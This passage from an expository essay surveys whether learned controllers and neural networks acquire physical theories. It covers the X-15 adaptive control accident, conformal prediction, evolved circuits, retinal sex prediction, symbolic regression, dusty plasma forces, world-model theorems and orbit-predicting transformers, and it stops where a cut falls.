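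A test with a model aircraft shows a fallback in use. In *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), experimenters made the aircraft less stable in roll by adding feedback to the flaps. The learning controller made large errors at first, but the oscillations died down as it updated its model. A human pilot also flew the altered aircraft by remote control, with difficulty, then switched back to the stable configuration to land. The pilot could switch back because the experimenters had reduced the stability deliberately and could restore it.

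A pilot on board is not always an independent backup when a controller fails. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15, an experimental rocket plane with an adaptive control system, went out of control at 230,000 feet and later broke up. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only flight accident to kill crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the control system's abnormal behaviour in simulation and designed an alternative they could prove stable.

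But a better adaptive controller might not have prevented the loss. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, attribute it to interacting failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments. These failures affected the decisions of the pilot, Adams, as well as the aircraft's movement. He could not reliably correct the automatic system while his own information was also poor.

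### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee without a model of the machine. Suppose a program predicts the position of a robot's hand, and an engineer measures its error in 99 cases not used for training. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being among the five largest, so the bound holds at least 95 per cent of the time.

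This works for any predictor and any distribution of errors. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new case could equally well have been any of the old ones. A worn gripper or a raised table breaks this assumption. The 95 per cent is also an average over all cases, so the misses might all occur with one kind of object.

Majumdar and colleagues used a conformal threshold to predict failures without running the robot. Their program measured how far each camera image was from the training images in the controller's own internal representation. They set the threshold to flag about 35 per cent of normal images, to match the failure rate under normal conditions. They then altered images with an image generator, for example by adding objects or changing the light, and took the fraction whose distance exceeded the threshold as the predicted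 failure rate.

The predictions differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. With 20 attempts per condition, chance alone would produce an average difference of up to about 9 points, so it could explain nearly all of the first difference but only part of the second. The conformal guarantee covers only how often the program flags normal images, while the link between an unusual image and a failed grasp is an empirical finding. The method also cannot detect changes the camera does not show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

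### Continuing to learn

A controller that keeps learning can correct for some changes that nobody predicted. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulation of an intact six-legged robot to build a large collection of different gaits. They then damaged the real robot's legs in several ways. The damaged robot tried a few promising gaits, updated its estimates of how well the others would work after each trial, and within two minutes found one that worked.

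A damaged robot can recover by trial and error only if its collection of gaits contains one that suits the damaged body. It must also survive its failed attempts, have readings that show which attempts went better, and finish before the damage changes again. The learner on Google's quantum processor had a similar limit, because it could follow slow drift but not sudden disturbances. Cully's robot recovered quickly partly because a simulator, with its built-in mechanics, had already narrowed the search.

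Continued learning adds its own feedback loop. In the counterexample, the controller never stopped adapting, and this adaptation drove K towards the limit. A learner that runs indefinitely therefore needs bounds on its settings or a rule for when to stop changing them.

### Theory as a bound on the unknown

The guarantees that involve the cap on K, the threshold on unmodelled effects and the safety filter at the wall each need a number that limits an effect the model omits. The learner's past success does not supply that number. In these cases, then, it is at least partly true that the theory left out of the learning is still needed to bound what the learner does not know.

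An engineer could calculate a safe cap for K without knowing what causes the lag, by shaking the machine at many frequencies and measuring how late it responds. By the definition used here, the measured lag is a regularity found without a theory. But the measurements cover only the machine's condition on the day of the test. To argue that the lag will stay within the bound in cold weather or after 1,000 hours of wear, the engineer needs either measurements under those conditions or an explanation of what causes the lag. Conformal prediction needs no physical bound, but it gives no guarantee once conditions change.

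General laws can supply a bound that extends further. If a 10-kilogram robot's battery and motors deliver at most 500 watts, the robot can gain no more than 500 joules in one second, so from rest on level ground it cannot exceed 10 metres a second in that time. This is true whatever the controller has learned, as long as the robot has no other store of energy, such as a compressed spring, and nothing outside pushes it.

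Farhadloo, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Physics-Guided Foundation Models*, propose building physical laws into large models, either in their design or through the training score. In their example, a network that predicts vehicle speeds produced fewer sudden jumps after they penalised rapid changes in acceleration. Such a penalty makes impossible predictions less likely but does not rule them out. Guaranteeing that a real machine stays within a limit still requires something to enforce that limit while the machine is running.

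## Can what was learned be explained afterwards?

An engineer could set a safety limit with more confidence after finding out what a controller had learned. But explaining a learned system can mean several different things, even for the frictionless spring. The rule fitted to its readings was

x(t+1) = 1.618 x(t) − x(t−1)

Someone might ask three questions about this rule, and each answer has to pass a different test.

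- Which inputs matter? The rule uses the last two readings and nothing earlier. To test this, change one input at a time. The prediction should respond to those two readings and to no others.
- What mechanism turns the inputs into an output? The rule multiplies the latest reading by 1.618 and subtracts the one before. To test this, alter a part and predict the result. Replacing 1.618 with 1.902 should give a rule that forecasts a spring with twice the period.
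- What law would predict behaviour in new conditions? The coefficient is 2cos(Δ√(k/m)), where Δ is the time between readings, k the stiffness and m the mass. To test this, predict the motion of a weight that nobody has yet hung on the spring, and then hang it.

The rule contains only two numbers, so a person can know its inputs and mechanism completely, but they still can't say what a heavier weight would do. Similarly, a person can read all 45 rows of the glider's strategy without learning why the air moves as it does.

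An explanation can also accurately describe how a program makes decisions but still be wrong about the world. The car that brakes when its brake light is on does use the light, but the light is not a reason to brake.

### A circuit that keeps time while idle

Thompson's evolved circuit uses only 32 active cells to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. People usually explain a machine by dividing it into parts with separate jobs, but even a small evolved circuit may have no such parts. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), Thompson and Layzell therefore combined several kinds of evidence to study the circuit. They varied the input, measured internal signals and power consumption, simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from separate chips, and examined its ancestors from the evolutionary run.

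The analysis began with a drawing of the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, divided into three parts, A, B and C, all containing loops. When the input goes high, the gates in A and B settle to fixed values within 0.02 microseconds. Part C, which supplies the output, also holds steady until the input falls. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the lower tone and 50 microseconds in each cycle of the higher one, so the circuit is idle for nearly all of that time.

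Yet the output depends on how long the input stayed high. When Thompson and Layzell sent in single pulses, the output reached its correct value within 200 billionths of a second of the end of each pulse.

Thompson and Layzell tested one possible explanation, that very brief signals circulated during the pulse and kept time. The circuit's power consumption dropped to its idle level during the pulse. They brought at least one signal from each loop out to the chip's pins and found no activity. They also built a small detector on the chip for extremely short signals, and it caught none. Neither the simulation nor the copy made from separate chips could distinguish the tones.

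The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, although the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The logic diagram therefore omits whatever stores the pulse's length.

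Thompson and Layzell could explain most of what happens after the pulse. Part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and B and C turn the differences in the first 100 billionths of a second into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this step in simulation. The step depends on delays in the connections from A, and the puzzling disconnected cells all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

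They could not explain how the pulse's length affects A's starting state. They ruled out heating within the chip, among other causes, and guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Even so, Thompson and Layzell argued that a partial explanation can be enough to answer an engineer's most important questions. A circuit with loops might work for months and then start behaving differently, and no short test would reveal this. But the high half of every cycle returns this circuit to the same logical state, so they considered such a failure very unlikely.

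That argument does not cover changes in the chip itself, such as the way its switching frequencies shift with temperature. An engineer who doesn't know what stores the pulse's length can't calculate the shift for an untested temperature or for a chip that has aged ten years, and would have to measure it.

### Telling a person's sex from the retina

Thompson and Layzell could at least draw their whole circuit. Nobody can do anything as useful with a network of 22 million adjustable numbers, the size Google researchers used in a 2018 study. In an earlier version of that study, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted age, blood pressure and sex, the last of which surprised eye specialists.

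The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups of test patients. This means that, for a randomly chosen man and woman, the networks' scores put the two in the right order 97 per cent of the time. Accuracy on single patients is lower, at about 91 per cent if the scores for men and women form two bell curves of equal width.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close, with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached a lower AUC of 0.80 in a more varied group of patients. The networks clearly find a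 usable regularity, but these scores don't show which one.

Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps that highlight the areas of a photograph a network relies on. They showed 100 heatmaps for each prediction to three ophthalmologists, without telling them what the network was predicting. For sex, the ophthalmologists agreed that the heatmap highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 per cent of cases, the blood vessels in 71 per cent and nothing specific in 50 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one heatmap could fall into several categories.

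These heatmaps came from smaller, less accurate networks that the group trained separately, so they may not apply to the networks that scored 0.97. Even an accurate heatmap shows only a location, so it can't show whether the useful feature of the optic disc is its shape, size or colour.

Korot and colleagues found evidence for a different location. On photographs from a London eye hospital, their network was right for 85.4 per cent of eyes with a healthy fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, and for 69.4 per cent of those with a diseased fovea. They concluded that the fovea is probably important. But the diseased eyes may also have differed in other ways from the mostly healthy eyes used in training. Covering the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes would be a more direct test.

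Their network was also right 77.0 per cent of the time on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to use. Some of the information therefore remains when the usual landmarks are hard to make out. Korot and colleagues suggest that the network uses slight variations in brightness that people can't see.

The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Munk's study again implicated the optic disc. Together, these studies have implicated the disc, the vessels and the fovea, which are most of the landmarks in a retinal photograph. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) aimed to compare networks using photographs centred on different parts of the retina, which tests location more directly than a heatmap does.

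Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan started instead from features that people can name. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that combines 42 measurements, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at nine places. The formula identifies the sex of people over 40 with 80.4 per cent accuracy. Compared with men, women tend to have a more oval disc, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc.

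So researchers can now describe part of the regularity, but this does not show that the networks use the same features. To test this, they could alter a photograph, for example by making the disc rounder, and check whether the network's score moves towards "male". Yamashita and colleagues write that the features behind the networks' predictions "remain elusive".

There is also no established biological reason for the differences. In one group of children, the accuracy of such a formula rose from 56 per cent at an average age of 8.5 to 73 per cent at 11.5. This suggests that sex hormones play a role, but the researchers have not yet tested that directly.

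### Searching for a short formula

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking for a formula from the start. Ordinary regression finds only the numbers in a formula, whereas symbolic regression searches for its form as well. One common method is a genetic algorithm like Thompson's, which evolves formulas instead of circuits. To favour short formulas, it can minimise

error + c · length

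where c sets how much the error must fall to justify a longer formula.

Suppose the spring has a period of 1, 2 and 3 seconds with weights of 1, 4 and 9 kilograms. Two formulas that fit these data exactly are

T = √m

T = 1 + (m − 1)/3 − (m − 1)(m − 4)/60

For a weight of 25 kilograms, the first formula correctly gives 5 seconds, while the second gives 0.6. Penalizing longer formulas selects the correct one here, but only if the search includes square roots. Real measurements also rarely fit any short formula exactly.

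De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) found in *Discovery of Physics from Data* that the second problem is serious even for falling balls. They used video of balls dropped about 35 metres from a bridge in Vancouver. They had usable records of two drops each for ten balls, including a golf ball, basketballs and light plastic balls with holes.

The group used sparse regression, a relative of symbolic regression that starts with a list of candidate terms. The list contained a constant and every product of height x and velocity v up to the third degree. The program fits a coefficient to each term, deletes the terms with small coefficients, and repeats until there are no more to delete. It needs the ball's acceleration, which has to be calculated from successive heights. At 15 frames a second, an error of 1 centimetre in each of three heights can change the calculated acceleration by up to 9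 metres per second squared, almost as much as gravity. The group therefore smoothed the heights first, but this removed only part of the error.

When the program fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a force that depended on height, which is wrong. Two equations had no air resistance at all. De Silva and colleagues then required every ball to have the same terms, with its own coefficients. This removed the false height term and left a constant and a term in v. For one drop of a plastic ball with holes, the result was

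acceleration = −9.81 − 0.56v

Velocity is negative during a fall, so the second term is an upward push, as air resistance should be. For one drop of a basketball, however, the equation was

acceleration = −6.71 + 0.15v

This describes weaker gravity and air that pulls the ball downwards. Across all the drops, the constant ranged from −6.71 to −9.81. Someone with only these equations might conclude, as Aristotle did, that gravity accelerates different objects at different rates.

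For most of the recorded fall, air resistance should have grown roughly with the square of the speed, but the program never selected a v² term. One reason is that it removed any term whose coefficient averaged less than 0.15 in size across the ten balls. A v² coefficient of 0.02 would fall far below that cutoff, yet at 20 metres per second it would change the acceleration by 8 metres per second squared. De Silva and colleagues found that the program also missed a v² term in simulated drops without any noise.

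Four equations of increasing length all fitted the recorded falls fairly well. When extended to 15 seconds, the longest equation for the golf ball gave a speed that grew without limit, a fault that had not been visible in its fit to the first few seconds.

The abstract of the first version of *Discovery of Physics from Data* claimed a viable model of air resistance, but the final version reports that discrepancies persist. De Silva and colleagues knew which equations were wrong because they already knew the physics. They point out that Galileo used ramps, probably to reduce the effect of the air. To find the missing v² term, they recommend new experiments with a denser fluid or large, light balls. If the recorded drops don't separate the effects, such experiments are needed whatever the fitting method.

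### Finding laws that hold across experiments

Requiring the same terms for every ball helped because a law should apply to more than one object. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes. The program received positions, lengths and times, with added noise, but had no definition of mass, force or energy.

The program picks an experiment and a few quantities, then searches for a combination that is always zero or always constant. If the same combination works in other experiments, the program proposes it as a general law. When a law fails in a new experiment, the program tries to repair it by adding a simple term. For example, it found that kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide but not when a ball hangs on a spring. Adding a term for the stretched spring made the total constant again.

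The program could also define new quantities by recording how to measure them. One definition of a ball's mass was the distance the ball stretched a standard spring. Another used how fast the ball oscillated on a spring. The program found that these gave the same values and kept only one.

In up to 1,200 rounds of search, the program produced an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. The laws included the conservation of energy and Newton's second law, each differing from the textbook form by a factor of 2. Because these laws apply to many arrangements, a person can use them to derive the equation for a complicated arrangement instead of searching for it.

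AI-Newton's title describes the system as having no prior physical knowledge, which is only partly true. The program had no mechanical laws, but people had already separated the world into balls and springs, given the program exact object types, and chosen experiments that isolate a few effects. The simulated data contained only elastic and gravitational forces, with nothing corresponding to the air that confused the analysis of the real balls. AI-Newton shows that a program can recover general laws from clean experiments, but the data came from equations its designers already knew.

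### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

A group at Emory University studied a real system whose forces physicists do not fully understand: a dusty plasma, which is an electrically charged gas containing small solid particles. In the experiments, 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floated in argon above a metal electrode. Charged atoms streamed down past the spheres and gathered in a wake below each one. As a result, two spheres can exert unequal forces on each other, and the streaming gas accounts for the difference.

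Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, tracked the spheres in three dimensions and trained a model to predict their horizontal acceleration. The study appeared in its final form in 2025. The model follows Newton's second law:

acceleration of sphere i = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the effect of sphere j on sphere i, eᵢ is the effect of the surroundings, γᵢ sets the drag of the gas, and v is velocity. All the effects are forces divided by the sphere's mass. A separate small network learns each of the three terms, and each network receives only the inputs that should matter for its term. The drag network, for example, receives only an indicator of the sphere's size.

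The model explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration in test data from all five experiments. As Yu's group points out, this shows only that the three terms add up correctly, because one network's error could cancel another's. The group therefore calculated the spheres' masses in two ways, from the drag and from the forces between spheres. The two results agreed closely, which is good evidence that the model had separated the forces correctly.

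The group could then read physical quantities from the trained networks. At a given height, the repulsion between two spheres approximately followed a standard formula:

force = (A/ρ) · (1/ρ + 1/λ) · e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the horizontal distance between them, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma hides a charge. Physicists usually assume that λ depends only on the plasma. In the fitted forces it was larger for larger spheres, and it varied by almost a factor of three.

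The charges were also unexpected. The simplest theory predicts that a sphere's charge grows as the cube root of its mass, so a sphere with eight times the mass should have twice the charge. The group instead found that charge grew as a power of mass that rose with gas pressure, from 0.30 to 0.80. At a power of 0.80, eight times the mass gives about 5.3 times the charge.

To check whether the method had produced these results, Yu and colleagues simulated spheres that obeyed the standard rules. The model recovered the correct masses and charges, so the deviations are probably real. The wakes can explain much of the behaviour of λ, and an earlier experiment also found that λ grew with particle size. The charges remain unexplained. Pressure could plausibly have an effect through collisions between charged atoms and the gas, but these should lower the power below one-third.

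This is a better explanation than any heatmap of the retina, because the group can name and measure each force. It is still not a law for new conditions, because the five experiments covered only three pressures, and without knowing what causes the trend, nobody can safely extend it to a fourth. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026), by other researchers, applies a related method, sparse regression, to simulated data.

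Yu's group could interpret its networks because, as with the statistics in the laboratory earthquake study, people had decided beforehand what each would represent.

### Inside a robot's controller

The designers of a robot foundation model don't assign a meaning to each of its internal numbers, so researchers have to look for meanings afterwards. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to read a chosen quantity from those numbers. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues used probes on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulated tasks, the probes identified the relations between objects and the stage of the robot's action with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers of the network. Lu and colleagues had expected information about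 objects to appear in earlier layers than information about actions, but did not find this pattern.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the robot uses it. The network might encode the colour of the wall, for instance, while the arm moves the same way whatever the colour. The information may also be reliable only in familiar situations, as with the robot whose count of button presses was accurate on demonstrations but not on its own runs.

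Changing the network's internal numbers is a stronger test. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found patterns of activity associated with ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm, without retraining. This explains a small part of the mechanism, but speed and direction describe the robot's own movement. An engineer would need to know how the network deals with weight and friction to predict whether the robot will drop a heavier or more slippery object.

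### Plausible explanations that fail

A heatmap can look plausible whatever the network has learned, and people tend to accept an explanation that points to something sensible. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends heatmaps to make sure that a model relies on plausible structures, such as blood vessels, and not on artefacts. But in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the numbers in trained networks with random ones, which destroyed what the networks had learned, and some widely used methods still produced very similar heatmaps. This was apparently because those methods mostly traced the edges in the image.

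Yamashita's formula gives each eye a score from 0 (typically male) to 1 (typically female). Smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57, almost entirely because about 70 per cent of the men smoked and only 15 per cent of the women. Within each sex, smokers and non-smokers had similar scores. The averages were 0.34 and 0.36 among men, and 0.65 and 0.64 among women.

A network that predicts smoking from retinal images could likewise succeed partly by recognising sex. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) examined this kind of indirect prediction in 3,000 people in Qatar.

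Researchers can also easily find a reason for a result after seeing it. Yamashita and colleagues found more female-looking retinas in women with high blood pressure than in other women. This is the opposite of what they expected if such retinas reflect higher levels of female hormones, which are thought to protect against high blood pressure. They then divided the women at age 50 and found the difference only in the older group. They suggest that women with high hormone levels had been protected until menopause. This could be true, but they formed the idea after seeing the data. When they analysed all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the score. They accept that the idea needs testing in more people.

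Interventions can mislead too. A grey patch over the fovea hides information, but it also makes the photograph unlike any in the training data, so the network might fail for that reason alone. Covering an equally large area elsewhere would help separate the two effects. Thompson and Layzell had a similar problem, because connecting a wire to measure a signal sometimes stopped their circuit from working.

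Changing one part at a time can also miss parts that do the same job. Suppose a controller reads two thermometers and uses whichever is working. Disconnecting either one has no effect, so testing each input separately would suggest that temperature doesn't matter, even though the controller fails when both are disconnected.

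## Does accurate prediction or control show that a theory has been learned?

A network may hold knowledge that nobody has found inside it, so researchers also look at what it can do. If a robot can reach almost any goal in its surroundings, it presumably contains some knowledge of how they work. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need another.

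Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent with a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, even if no one built one in. The good regulator theorem of 1970 aimed at a similar conclusion, but Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that a controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which would be true even of a machine that always did the same thing.

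### Finding a world model in an agent's choices

The new theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and the world model is a table of these probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is a special case of Zhu's p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) in which the latest observation is the only part of the history needed.

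A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal of this kind its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability possible. It must also choose its actions without randomness. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

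|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error is at most about 0.11. With 5,001 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.011. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Yet if it achieves even that rate on goals with 501 sub-goals, it must contain an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.02, so it might treat the event as impossible.

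The proof shows how to extract these numbers from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens with probability 0.7. Its goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. It must commit to one option with its first action, turning left for the first or right for the second. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so a perfect robot turns right. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so it turns left. If the robot switches at 7, the door's probability of opening must be between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range. A robot that only has to reach half the best possible chance could choose wrongly when r is 6 or 7, so it might switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

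An agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a world model. If it has two buttons and must open a door at once, it has to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Similarly, the program that set the machine's dial to 3 ended up with one number, which isn't enough to reconstruct the output at other speeds.

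They also tried the extraction on an agent in a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training data, the agent could handle longer goals, and the extracted table became more accurate at about the rate in the theorem. But the agent always failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method can therefore work on agents that don't meet the conditions, at least in a very small world.

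### Random choices and hidden states

Real robots rarely see the whole state of the world, and many learned controllers choose their actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that acts at random must have a δ below one-half. The probabilities of the two halves of the door goal add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the door. This is always at least half the best possible chance. For goals with 101 sub-goals, a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't act at random.

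Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't act at random, simpler goals are enough. A robot might have to choose between having the door open several times in a row and having it fail to open once. If it prefers three openings in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to four openings in a row, the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

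The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and not to the sensor readings. An agent whose sensor reports only the spring weight's distance from the centre could get the weight to the right of the centre without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to readings, even a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world. People who train controllers on sensor readings usually score them on sensor readings too. The proof also assumes unlimited time, so wandering at random is as good as any other way of reaching a state. The result may be false if speed matters.

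### Adapting to a changed world

Both theorems concern new goals in a world that stays the same. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had earlier proved a result about changes in the world: an agent that can make good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which quantities influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to calculate the effects of an intervention.

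Suppose a program has to determine whether a bearing is hot, and in its training data hot bearings vibrate. The data would look the same whether vibration heats the bearing or heat makes it vibrate. If somebody then shakes the bearing from outside, it is more likely to be hot if vibration causes heat, but the shaking makes no difference if heat causes vibration. A program that answers correctly after this and every similar intervention must therefore distinguish between the two causal models. In the proof, interventions are mixed in varying proportions, and the mixture at which the best decision changes gives the strength of each influence as well as its direction.

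A perfect agent contains the exact causal model. If an agent makes small errors, the model's error grows in proportion to how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones, and the model may omit weak influences. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can reach any goal in a fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other.

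The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the quantities that determine the score. It applies to a program that diagnoses a bearing, but not to one that controls the motor, since slowing the motor changes the bearing's temperature. The theorem also requires robustness to a very demanding set of shifts, including interventions on every relevant quantity. None of the robot policies described earlier has been shown to be this robust, and several failed when somebody moved a camera.

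### Is a table of probabilities a theory?

Most of the controllers in the experiments on real machines had a single goal. LIGO's network only steadies mirrors, so researchers can't test it by offering a choice between two long tasks. The glider's training used a table of transition probabilities, but the finished strategy doesn't include that table.

Other conditions fail for physical reasons. A robot that breaks a cup cannot return to the state in which the cup was whole, and wear gradually changes the probabilities. A robot foundation model that follows written instructions is closer to the kind of agent the theorem describes, because it accepts many goals. But it would also have to succeed at long either-or tasks at a guaranteed rate, which a hundred trials of one task cannot establish. If a controller doesn't meet the conditions, the theorem can't settle whether it has a world model.

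Where the theorem does apply, the agent contains a table of transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 2,000 entries. An engineer could use it to predict the likely result of any sequence of actions, and so to plan. But the table contains no explanation of its entries and, like the rule fitted to the spring, it describes only one fixed world.

A causal model comes closer to a theory because it covers what happens when conditions change. It is still limited to the quantities and interventions it includes, and an agent may contain it in a form nobody can read. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

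### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The history of astronomy gives a reason to doubt that prediction requires a theory of forces. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and his model predicted their positions very accurately. It did not explain why the orbits were ellipses, and it could not be used for problems other than orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that applied much more widely.

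In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would make the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun of random mass and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

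They tested what the transformer had learned with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias shows most clearly when data are scarce, because the learner has to fill in the rest. So they trained copies of the model further on many small, made-up datasets and examined how each copy extended the pattern to new cases.

In a simple game, a counter moves left or right along a line of five positions, or stays where it is, and a network learns to predict legal moves from the moves so far. The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on the labels of 100 move sequences. If the network keeps track of the position, it should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place. Over many random labellings, it should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The researchers test both expectations.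 A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the network's answers are uninformative. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction had always been a legal move. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal, and the three middle positions all allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, the board it produced often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

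Learning to predict moves did help with other tasks, however. A transformer trained to say which Othello player had more pieces was right 96 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75 per cent if it had not. In general, networks that scored better on the probe also did better on new tasks of this kind. The networks had learned something reusable about the board, even if it was less than the full board.

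For the planets, the relevant state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of this state. After further training, the transformer gave similar outputs for some orbits with very different states, and different outputs for some with nearly the same state.

They then trained it to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

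F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression to find a formula for the transformer's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

This test would be unfair if the transformer had only the positions to learn from, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no model could work out the force from them. But the extra training data included two true forces from each orbit in the test. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so the transformer only had to learn how the force changes with distance. A much simpler program received the true state and copied the forces from the most similar cases. Symbolic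 regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

That program was given the masses, positions and velocities, while the transformer had to infer them. The comparison therefore shows that the task was possible, but not that it was equally easy for both. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both paths carry information about the masses, but it did no better.

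In a smaller experiment, three general-purpose language models from 2025 received the positions in an orbit and ten of the forces, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining forces were poor. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The orbit experiment is strong evidence that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning them in a form it can easily reuse to predict forces. It is weaker evidence that the transformer had no physical knowledge, since it might have represented the orbits accurately in some other way.

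### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for such a representation and traced much of the failure to the transformer's design. They changed three things.

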